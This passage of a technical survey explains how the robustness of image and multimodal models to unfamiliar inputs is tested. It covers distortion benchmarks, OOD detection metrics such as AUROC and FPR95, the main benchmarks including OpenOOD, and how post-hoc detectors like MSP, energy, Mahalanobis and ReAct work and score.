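| Glitched | Shifts strips of the image and its colours | 69.8% | 96.8% |
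| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with overlapping shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | Pastes pieces of other images on top | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Before the further training, average accuracy across the six distortions was 57%, compared with 99.8% on clean images. Part of this loss is by design, because the strongest distortions were chosen so that either people or a standard vision transformer could do no better than guess. But the last column shows that the distorted images still contain enough information for a much higher score. The network may reach that score using cues that no person would use.

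It is less certain how unfamiliar LAION-C's distortions are. Besides searching LAION, Li and colleagues compared LAION-C with ImageNet-C in two ways. They found that LAION-C is much harder for models than a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. It is also farther from LAION, at about 70 versus about 40 for ImageNet-C on a standard measure of the distance between two image collections. The difficulty is weak evidence of unfamiliarity because familiar pictures can also be hard. The distance is better evidence, although it depends on the features of a CLIP network.

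Nineteen students took the same test in a dark laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. For each distortion, Li and colleagues compared the best student with their best model. The two were about equal on the mosaic, glitched and vertical-line images, though the best student beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The best model was far ahead on the other three distortions. A few years earlier, people had easily beaten the best networks on distorted images.

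The comparison favours the models somewhat, because the researchers picked the best of a large number of them and limited people's viewing time. Most models still did worse than the students on the mosaic and glitched images. The models also made different mistakes from the students. On a scale where 1 means that two observers fail on exactly the same images and 0 means no more agreement than chance, agreement between models and students was between 0 and 0.4. A person checking a model's work therefore can't assume that the model will fail on the images that people find difficult.

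### Multimodal models and overlooked objects

Multimodal language models train on so much data that it is hard to name a class of object missing from it. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for familiar objects in unfamiliar roles or forms, such as an object that has little to do with the main subject of the picture. They took labelled street scenes and everyday photographs and used two image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each label matched its picture. They counted an image-label pair as OOD if the match was very weak or if another label matched better. A pair was hard if both models flagged it and simple if only one did.

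For each pair they asked whether the image contains the object and, separately, whether it does not, so always answering "yes" scores 50%.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Simple OOD pairs | Hard OOD pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |

Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard pairs to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the ordinary pairs to 78.1%.

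These drops partly reflect how Lin and colleagues chose the pairs. They kept the objects that two image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, had trouble matching, and other models may have trouble with the same ones. Replacing these two with other models changed the scores by at most about two points, so the result doesn't depend on that particular pair. But all of these selectors learned to match images with texts. And a bicycle half hidden at the edge of a street scene is hard to spot for many reasons besides being unfamiliar. The tested models are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so we can't infer much from its scores about the best models of late 2026.

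Models of that generation were also vulnerable to shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested vision-language models on questions with misleading cues, and the best model scored 37.9%.

### Right once, or right every time?

The models of late 2026 do far better on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, wording or visual details but require the same skill. The correct answer may also change.

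Each model answered every question six times. If it was right c times out of six, the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Five correct answers give 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct. One wrong answer in 24 therefore lowers a family's score from 100% to 33%.

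| Model | One try | Four tries at one question, all correct | Sixteen tries across a family, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be correct. Some drop is inevitable under this stricter rule. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread randomly across questions, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because its errors are concentrated on a few questions, which it tends to get wrong every time.

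The variants are more relevant to small shifts. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one of the four questions, whereas a model that lacked the skill should fail most of a family. Different models often failed the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions together produced only 11 wrong answers. As with a photograph shifted by one pixel, a change that seems unimportant to a person can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed.

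These scores don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of earlier models got it wrong. Nearly all the models in the table came out after the questions were finished, so the selection wasn't aimed at them, but it still favours questions that are difficult for language models.

People working with pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower score than the best models got on a single try. This overstates human accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues had removed questions that fewer than three of four people solved. Each person answered a question only once and saw none of the variants, so nobody knows how people would score under the 16-answer rule.

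In 73% of the remaining wrong answers, the model had misread the picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. Longer reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score under the 16-answer rule rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Larger models were usually more reliable than smaller ones from the same company, but Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8%, five points more than Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon.

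## How is out-of-distribution detection tested?

Researchers test whether a detector can distinguish images of the classes a classifier was trained on from images that belong to none of them. Accuracy can't measure performance on the second group because every answer the classifier can give is wrong. Researchers usually take these unfamiliar images from another public dataset, and a detector that does very well with one such dataset may do badly with another.

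### Scoring a detector

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) set out the procedure that most tests still follow. Researchers train a classifier on an in-distribution dataset such as CIFAR-10, then mix the test images from that dataset with images from a dataset that has other classes. The detector gives every image a score, and the researchers compare the scores of the two groups.

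Suppose that a higher score means a more familiar image, and that the test has four images from each group:

- **ID images:** 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60
- **OOD images:** 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40

AUROC is the same measure as the AUC of the pneumonia networks. Here it is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. The four ID images and four OOD images form 16 pairs. The ID images at 0.95 and 0.90 each score higher than all four OOD images, the one at 0.80 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than two. The ID image therefore scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 81%. Random scores would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

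AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, researchers lower the threshold step by step and plot the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted. In the example, the detector has accepted two of the four ID images by the time it accepts its first OOD image, three by the second, and all four by the third and fourth. The area under the curve is the average of these four shares, (0.5 + 0.75 + 1 + 1)/4, which is again 81%.

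AUROC covers every threshold, but a detector in use needs just one. FPR95 uses the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images and measures the share of OOD images that are also accepted, so lower is better. Accepting at least 95% of four ID images means accepting all four, so the threshold is 0.60. The OOD images at 0.85 and 0.70 are also accepted, so the FPR95 is 50%.

The third common metric, AUPR, is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector flags. If the detector flags the images from least to most familiar, the four OOD images come first, second, fourth and sixth. Precision at those points is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6. The average, 85%, is a standard estimate of the area. Papers call this AUPR-Out. AUPR-In is the same calculation for accepting ID images instead of flagging OOD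 ones.

Unlike AUROC and FPR95, AUPR depends on how common OOD images are in the test. If the example had ten ID images at each of the four ID scores, its AUROC and FPR95 would not change, but its AUPR-Out would fall from 85% to 60%. Random scores give an AUPR-Out roughly equal to the share of OOD images, which differs greatly between tests. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) used one OOD image for every five ID images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on medical images, including frames from surgical videos. Its supplement reports 427 ID images for the surgical test and an average of about 25,000 images per OOD dataset, so random scores would give an AUPR-Out of about 98% on a dataset of that average size.

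### Two metrics with one name

FPR95 is short for "false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate", so its meaning depends on which group counts as positive. The definition above treats ID images as positive, so FPR95 is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID images. If OOD images are positive instead, it is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images.

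In the example, both versions happen to equal 50%. If the most familiar OOD image had scored 0.97 instead of 0.85, the first version would still be 50%, but the second would be 100% because detecting that image would mean flagging every ID image too.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat in-distribution (ID) data as the positive class, others treat out-of-distribution data as positive, and some don't specify which they use. Usage still varied in 2026, when *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* treated ID images as positive and a benchmark for software agents treated anomalies as positive. AUROC is the same either way, which is one reason it is the safest figure to compare across papers.

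The two versions also require different data to set the threshold. An engineer can set a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images using only ID images, but a threshold that catches 95% of OOD images depends on the OOD dataset, so the test uses a different threshold for each one. A deployed system has only one threshold, and nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs it will receive.

A single threshold can work very differently on different datasets. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, a detector based on adjusted softmax probabilities, and reported that it cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran ODIN on a CIFAR-10 classifier with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. It wrongly accepted 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet (a reduced-size version of 200 ImageNet classes),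 11.4% of the scenes in LSUN, and 50.9% of the house-number photographs in SVHN.

They then used CIFAR-100 images to choose a stricter threshold. ODIN now accepted only 17.0% of the SVHN images, but it also flagged 19.6% of the CIFAR-10 images, about four times as many as before.

AUROC has a further limitation, which is that it depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gave every ID image 0.51 and every OOD image 0.49 would have a perfect AUROC, although a tiny error in the threshold would ruin it. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed a metric that penalises such narrow gaps by averaging the two kinds of error over all thresholds. For familiarity scores between 0 and 1, it works out as

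AUTC = (1 − average ID score + average OOD score) / 2

An AUTC of zero is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The detector with scores of 0.51 and 0.49 gets 0.49. Stretching or squeezing the scores changes AUTC even when the images stay in the same order, which is a weakness because the detector could still make all the same decisions with suitable thresholds.

### Why a good score can still mean mostly false alarms

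Most OOD tests contain many OOD images, but unfamiliar inputs are rare in many applications. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD, and its detector has an FPR95 of 60%, meaning that it accepts 60% of OOD inputs at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. At that threshold, the detector flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs (495) and 40% of the 100 OOD inputs (40). Only 40 of its 535 flags are correct, and it misses 60 OOD inputs.

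The general formula for the share of flags that are right is

precision = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of inputs that are OOD, c is the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches, and f is the share of ID inputs that it wrongly flags. The same detector gives very different results as π changes.

| OOD inputs among 10,000 | Flags | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,250 | 2,000 | 89% |
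| 1,000 | 850 | 400 | 47% |
| 100 | 535 | 40 | 7% |
| 10 | about 504 | 4 | 0.8% |

An FPR95 of 60% is realistic for difficult images. Gutbrod and colleagues measured the average FPR95 on the OOD images most like the training data. It was 62.6% for a detector that compares each image with its nearest neighbours in the training set, and 91.7% for the rule that flags images with low softmax probabilities.

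If 100 of the 10,000 inputs are OOD, even a detector with an FPR95 of zero would flag 595 inputs at this threshold, and 495 of those would be ID. A more lenient threshold might flag fewer ID inputs and still catch most of the OOD ones, but FPR95 can't show this because it describes only one threshold.

Other detection tasks have the same problem. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared systems for spotting AI-generated images. When 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of the flags from one system were right, compared with 13% for a combination of several systems, because the combination raised false alarms about nine times as often. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes a contest in which teams built systems to find early signs of cancer in the oesophagus. Several teams had strong AUROC-style scores, but when the systems had to find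 nearly all the cases at a realistic rate of disease, fewer than 4% of each team's flags were right.

### From house numbers to ImageNet

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the name "out-of-distribution detection" and the practice of reusing existing datasets as OOD data. Earlier anomaly research had often relied on poor or private data. Reusing public datasets made tests easy to run and repeat, but those datasets often differed from the ID data in much more than their classes.

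The first dataset pairs were small and mostly easy. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested CIFAR-10 classifiers against scene photographs and random noise, and MNIST handwritten-digit classifiers against typed letters, other handwritten characters and greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Even their simple softmax rule reached an AUROC of 95% on CIFAR-10 against scenes, though only 85% on MNIST against typed letters. Later papers added SVHN's house numbers and a collection of textures.

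Ahmed (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, objected that these dataset pairs mostly test for differences that don't matter to the classifier's task. A detector can separate CIFAR-10 from house numbers by differences in colour or sharpness, without assessing whether the image shows a new kind of object. Zhang and colleagues rejected two popular OOD datasets, resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, because their images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial.

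A harder test is to train on CIFAR-100 and use CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, or the reverse. Both datasets come from Tiny Images, so their pictures look alike and differ mainly in their classes. But the classes can be hard for anyone to tell apart. Pickup trucks, for example, belong to CIFAR-100 but not to CIFAR-10. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) compared the CIFAR-10 images that detection missed with the most similar CIFAR-100 images and concluded that unclear classes and labels may explain some of the misses.

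By 2022, scores on some of the older dataset pairs were above 99%, and researchers were moving to ImageNet, but they had not agreed on which OOD datasets to use. Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern. This inconsistency made it hard to compare detectors across papers.

### OpenOOD

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, tried to solve this with a shared set of tests and a single code library. The first version has nine benchmarks and 35 methods. Four of the benchmarks test OOD detection, with MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet as the ID data. Four more come from open-set recognition, a closely related field. The last comes from industrial inspection, where a system trained on flawless products has to find defects such as scratches.

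The second version, OpenOOD v1.5, appeared in 2023, with a journal version in 2024. It drops MNIST as ID data and adds ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet that takes less computation. Its four standard benchmarks are:

| ID data | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
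| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Places365 contains photographs of scenes. SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 classes from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection related to ImageNet-1K. NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected images. For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues report one AUROC averaged over the near-OOD sets and another averaged over the far-OOD sets.

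The split between near-OOD and far-OOD datasets is based on content for CIFAR and on difficulty for ImageNet. CIFAR's near-OOD images show particular objects, as CIFAR's own images do, while its far-OOD images show digits, textures or scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for a split by content, so its near-OOD group contains the datasets on which detectors scored worst.

On ImageNet, near-OOD means "hard for existing detectors". Detectors score lower on the near-OOD sets partly because those sets were chosen for their difficulty, so the lower scores are weak evidence that resemblance to the training data makes an image hard to detect. The labels also depend on the other datasets in the benchmark. The first version of OpenOOD grouped iNaturalist and OpenImage-O with its near-OOD sets for ImageNet, and v1.5 moved both to far-OOD.

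Many detectors have adjustable settings, such as how many neighbours to compare an image with. In several earlier papers, researchers chose these settings using the OOD images they later tested on, which makes the results too optimistic. OpenOOD v1.5 therefore sets aside separate validation data. For the CIFAR benchmarks, it uses 1,000 CIFAR test images as ID validation data and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes as OOD validation data. For ImageNet, it uses 5,000 ImageNet images as ID data and 1,763 OpenImage-O images as OOD data. Researchers pick the settings with the best AUROC on these images and then run the test once.

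Some detectors also train on examples of OOD images, known as outliers. The first version of OpenOOD allowed the outliers for training, validation and testing to share classes, but v1.5 does not. A detector trained on pictures of apples and tested on other pictures of apples would only have to recognise a known class, which is ordinary classification. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues built a training set of outliers from 597 ImageNet classes that appear in neither the CIFAR datasets nor the OOD test sets. They provide none for ImageNet-1K because they found it hard to gather images that don't overlap with the test sets.

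The rule applies to image classes but not to the collections the images come from. In the CIFAR benchmarks, the validation outliers and one of the near-OOD test sets both come from Tiny ImageNet, so a detector's settings may work better on images from that collection than on images from elsewhere. Training outliers can give a similar advantage. Zhang and colleagues found that training outliers helped mainly when the test outliers looked like them.

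Researchers still use OpenOOD's tests. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) keeps its official near and far groups, and *OpenHAIV* (2025) mentions an extension called OpenOOD-VLM for models like CLIP. OpenOOD v1.5 has two more benchmarks that add covariate-shifted images of the trained classes, and the detector should accept these images.

### Open-set recognition

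Open-set recognition has the same goal as OOD detection, which is to classify images of known classes and reject the rest. The two fields developed separately and differ mainly in their tests. In open-set recognition, researchers split the classes of one dataset. They might train a classifier on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and use the other four as unknowns. Since the result depends on which classes they withhold, they repeat the experiment with other splits, often five in all, and train a new classifier each time. In an OOD benchmark, they train one classifier on all the classes of a dataset and use images from several other datasets as unknowns.

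Splitting a dataset removes most of the shortcuts that Ahmed criticized, because the known and unknown images come from the same source. But it also makes the task smaller and less realistic. Few people would use a classifier for six kinds of object, and four unknown classes are a poor sample of everything else in the world. As a compromise, the near-OOD sets in OpenOOD pair full-sized training sets with at least one OOD dataset from the same source as the ID data.

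The choice between the two kinds of test may matter less than this history suggests. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* ran methods from both fields on both kinds of test and found that a method that did well on one usually did well on the other.

### Medicine, driving, text and control

The medical benchmarks in *OpenMIBOOD* cover microscope images of cells, frames from gallbladder operations and brain scans. Gutbrod and colleagues ran 24 post-hoc detectors on 14 datasets and found that detectors using a network's features did better than those using its logits or probabilities, whereas the reverse tends to be true on the ordinary photographs in ImageNet. On the surgical frames, the feature-based detectors had an average AUROC of 71%, while those based on logits or probabilities averaged 49%, about the same as guessing. When the classifier labelled an instrument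 a "grasper", it gave that label an average probability of 79% on in-distribution frames but 94% on frames of unfamiliar robotic instruments, so a rule that flags low probabilities would tend to flag the wrong frames.

The detector with the highest average AUROC, 96% on near-OOD images, compares features from several layers of the network with those of the training images. It detected new types of cell almost perfectly when the slides also came from a different scanner and institution, but did much worse when the scanner and institution were the same. Like the pneumonia networks that identified the hospital, this detector relied heavily on differences in how the images were made.

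In driving, an OOD detector also has to show where the unfamiliar object is. Segmentation networks label every pixel of a road scene, so the detector scores every pixel. Object-detection networks draw boxes around things, and the detector scores each box. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) examines a common box-based test that uses driving images, among others, as ID data and everyday photographs as OOD data. The test counts every box in an OOD photograph as an error, whether or not the box contains an unfamiliar object. It also scores only the boxes that the network draws, so it doesn't penalize missing an unfamiliar object altogether, which could be the worst failure for a car.

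Researchers use the same metrics for text, according to *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023). Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label the parts of speech in newspaper articles and tested whether they could use its softmax probabilities to detect words from other sources. The AUROC was 80% for tweets but only 61% for blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. The network is far older than today's language models, but the gap resembles the one between far-OOD and near-OOD images.

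When an agent controls a machine, a detector's scores can drift over time even if nothing is wrong. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on an agent that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. They introduced one of nine faults a third of the way through each 500-step run. To account for drift, they compared the scores after the fault with scores from the same steps of normal runs. Under this comparison, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54, which means it had mostly been separating late steps from early ones.

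The highest AUROC any detector achieved was 0.999 for noisy sensors but only 0.636 for a fault that changed the effect of firing the main engine. The detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.874, predicts the spacecraft's next state and measures the error. It took an average of 272 of the 334 steps remaining after the fault to raise an alarm, counting runs with no alarm as 334 steps. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score from normal validation runs, and many scores after a fault were below that threshold even though they were unusual for that moment of the landing. A detector based on recent trends in the sensor readings had a slightly lower average AUROC, 0.839, but raised its alarm after 49 steps.

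## How do the main detectors work, and how well do they score?

Most detectors are post-hoc, meaning they work with an already trained classifier without changing it. They differ mainly in whether they measure the classifier's outputs, its features, or both. On the standard ImageNet test with a ResNet-50, the strongest detector in a 2026 comparison has an AUROC of 84% on near-OOD images and 97% on far-OOD images. The simple softmax rule from 2016 scores 76% and 85%.

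### Scores from the outputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel's rule uses the maximum softmax probability, or MSP:

MSP(x) = maxₖ exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit for class k, and a low MSP marks an image as OOD. The classifier already computes these probabilities, so the rule adds almost no computation.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so an image with logits (4, 1, 0) and one with logits (8, 5, 4) both get an MSP of 0.94, although the network responded much more strongly to the second. MSP discards the strength of the response, which is useful evidence if the network responds more strongly to the kinds of object in its training data.

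Two other detectors keep it. The maximum logit is simply the largest zₖ, which is 4 for the first image and 8 for the second. Energy combines all the logits:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Familiar images should have low energy. The first image has an energy of −4.07 and the second −8.07, so the second looks more familiar.

The logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit plus the energy. For the first image, that is 4 − 4.066 = −0.066, and exp(−0.066) is 0.94. Adding 4 to every logit raises the maximum logit by 4 and lowers the energy by 4, so MSP stays the same.

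ODIN, from 2017, changes MSP in two ways. It first divides the logits by a large number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 1,000, the logits (4, 1, 0) give a largest probability of 0.3341, barely above one third. At such a high temperature, the score is approximately

1/K + (z_max − z̄) / (KT)

where K is the number of classes, z_max is the largest logit and z̄ is the average logit. ODIN therefore ranks images by how far the top logit stands above the average.

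The second change is a small adjustment to every pixel, in whichever direction raises the top probability:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p_max(x))

ODIN then scores the adjusted image x̃. The adjustment tends to raise the score more for ID images than for OOD ones. It also slows detection, because ODIN must compute how each pixel affects the output and then run the network again.

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) introduce LogitGap in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. This detector averages the differences between the largest logit and each of the others, so the logits (4, 1, 0) score (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. The logits (8, 5, 4) also score 3.5, so LogitGap ignores the overall size of the logits, which energy keeps, although the authors criticise softmax for ignoring it. When LogitGap uses all the logits, it ranks images in essentially the same order as softmax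 at a very high temperature. A refined version uses only the highest logits, because those of very unlikely classes are similar for ID and OOD images and mostly add noise.

### Distances between features

Feature-based detectors assume that training images occupy certain regions of the feature space and that unfamiliar images tend to fall outside them. A popular version, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses the Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe the form that most researchers now use. It starts with the average features μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary around their class averages. The distance from an image to class c is

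d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

where φ(x) is the list of the image's features. The detector flags the image if even the smallest of these distances is large.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ adjusts each deviation for how much the feature normally varies. Suppose a photograph differs from the average dog by 2 units in each of two unrelated features, one with a variance of 4 and the other 0.25. The first adds 2²/4 = 1 to the distance and the second adds 2²/0.25 = 16, because a deviation of 2 is much more unusual for the second feature.

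Ren and colleagues added a correction in 2021. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts d₀(x), the distance from the image to the average of the whole training set, computed with a covariance matrix that ignores classes:

relative distance = min_c d_c(x) − d₀(x)

Suppose two images are both 30 units from their nearest class, but the first is 28 units from the overall average and the second is 10. Their relative distances are 30 − 28 = 2 and 30 − 10 = 20. The first image may be unusual in a way that has little to do with its class, such as its lighting, whereas the second looks like an ordinary photograph that fits none of the classes.

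The nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of each class. It scales every feature vector to length one and measures the distance from the new image to its kth nearest training image. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) note in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* that this method captures fine detail but requires storing training features. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image, so the full set for ImageNet-1K contains about 2.6 billion numbers.

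Yahiaoui and colleagues propose a more compact summary. They divide each class into clusters of similar images and record the lowest and highest value of each feature in each cluster. The basic score is the number of a new image's features that fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting cluster in its predicted class.

### Combining features and outputs

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds the "none of these" option that softmax lacks. Training features vary mostly along a limited number of directions. ViM splits a new image's features into a part that lies along those directions and a remainder r(x). The length of the remainder, multiplied by a constant α, becomes the logit of an extra class:

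ViM(x) = exp(α‖r(x)‖) / [exp(α‖r(x)‖) + Σₖ exp(zₖ)]

The constant puts the extra logit on the same scale as the largest ordinary logits of the training images. For an image with ordinary logits (4, 1, 0), an extra logit of 1 gives the new class a probability of 0.04, and an extra logit of 5 gives it 0.72. MSP would be 0.94 in both cases.

Other detectors edit the features and then compute the energy from the resulting logits. OOD images often produce a few abnormally large features, so ReAct, from 2021, replaces each feature φⱼ with min(φⱼ, c), where the cap c comes from the training data. With a cap of 3, an image with features (2, 2, 1, 1) is unaffected, but one with features (9, 0, 0.5, 0) has them reduced to (3, 0, 0.5, 0), which weakens the classifier's response to it.

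ASH sets most of an image's features to zero and enlarges the rest. Its successor, SCALE, keeps all the features and multiplies them by exp(r), where

r(x) = (sum of all features) / (sum of the features above the pth percentile)

Suppose two images have five features each, and only the largest feature in each image is above the percentile. The features (3, 2, 2, 2, 1) give r = 10/3 and a multiplier of 28, while (6, 1, 1, 1, 1) give r = 10/6 and a multiplier of 5.3. The larger multiplier lowers the energy further, so the image with more even features looks more familiar. Unlike ASH, SCALE leaves the classifier's answers unchanged.

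*AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2025) makes the percentile depend on the image. It slightly changes the 5% of pixel values that matter least to the prediction and measures how much the largest features change in response. They usually change more for OOD images, and a larger change lowers both the percentile and the multiplier. Choosing the pixel values at random works about as well and saves time.

### Training on outliers

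Outlier exposure changes the classifier itself, by teaching it to spread its probability evenly over all the classes when it sees an outlier. With training images x labelled y, outliers x′ and K classes, the loss that training tries to reduce is

average of [−log p(y|x)] + λ × average of [−(1/K) Σₖ log p(k|x′)]

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when the network gives every class a probability of 1/K, and λ sets its weight. For three classes, an outlier with logits (4, 1, 0) adds 2.40 to the second average, while one with equal logits adds only log 3, or 1.10. Engineers hope the network will also give flat predictions for other kinds of unfamiliar images, which MSP can then flag.

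### Detectors for image-text models

CLIP turns an image's similarities to the class texts into softmax probabilities. Maximum concept matching (MCM) uses the largest of these probabilities as its score. Liang and colleagues note that this is the same calculation as MSP.

NegLabel makes use of CLIP's much wider vocabulary. It adds a long list of words that are unlike the names of the trained classes and computes the share of the softmax probability that goes to the trained classes:

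NegLabel(x) = Σ_classes exp(sₖ/τ) / [Σ_classes exp(sₖ/τ) + Σ_added words exp(sⱼ/τ)]

Here sₖ is the cosine similarity between the image and the text for class or word k, and τ is the softmax temperature. Suppose the classes are dog, cat and horse, and a photograph of a teapot has similarities of 0.20, 0.19 and 0.19 to those classes. With τ = 0.01, the MCM score is 0.58. If the list includes "kettle", with a similarity of 0.28, the three trained classes together get less than 0.1% of the probability, and the detector flags the image.

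An added word helps only if the unfamiliar image resembles what the word names. Liang and colleagues also caution that detectors that use outside vocabularies generally work only for semantic shift. NegLabel's benchmark scores need careful interpretation too. It takes its words from WordNet, the dictionary that also supplied ImageNet's class names, so its list may include names of classes in the OOD test sets.

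### The OpenOOD v1.5 results

Zhang and colleagues ran most of these detectors on the same networks, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 85.2 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Maximum logit | 76.5 | 89.6 | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 | 87.6 | 91.2 |
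| ODIN | 74.8 | 89.5 | 82.9 | 88.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4 | 74.3 | 84.2 | 89.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0 | 86.4 | 89.8 | 92.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 93.0 |
| ViM | 72.1 | 92.7 | 88.7 | 93.5 |
| ReAct | 77.4 | 93.7 | 87.1 | 90.4 |
| ASH | 78.2 | 95.7 | 75.3 | 78.5 |

No detector scores highest on every benchmark. ASH has the highest scores on ImageNet-1K but the lowest on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour detector scores highest on CIFAR-10's near-OOD images but does worse than MSP on ImageNet's near-OOD images. The Mahalanobis detector is only slightly better than chance on ImageNet's near-OOD images, but subtracting the distance to the overall average raises its AUROC by more than 20 points.

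Most of the progress on ImageNet was on far-OOD images. ASH beats MSP by 10.5 points there but by only 2.2 points on near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is partly because researchers had mainly designed and tested detectors on far-OOD data. Similarly, the energy score, which keeps the strength of the logits, beats MSP by about four points on far-OOD images but not at all on near-OOD ones.

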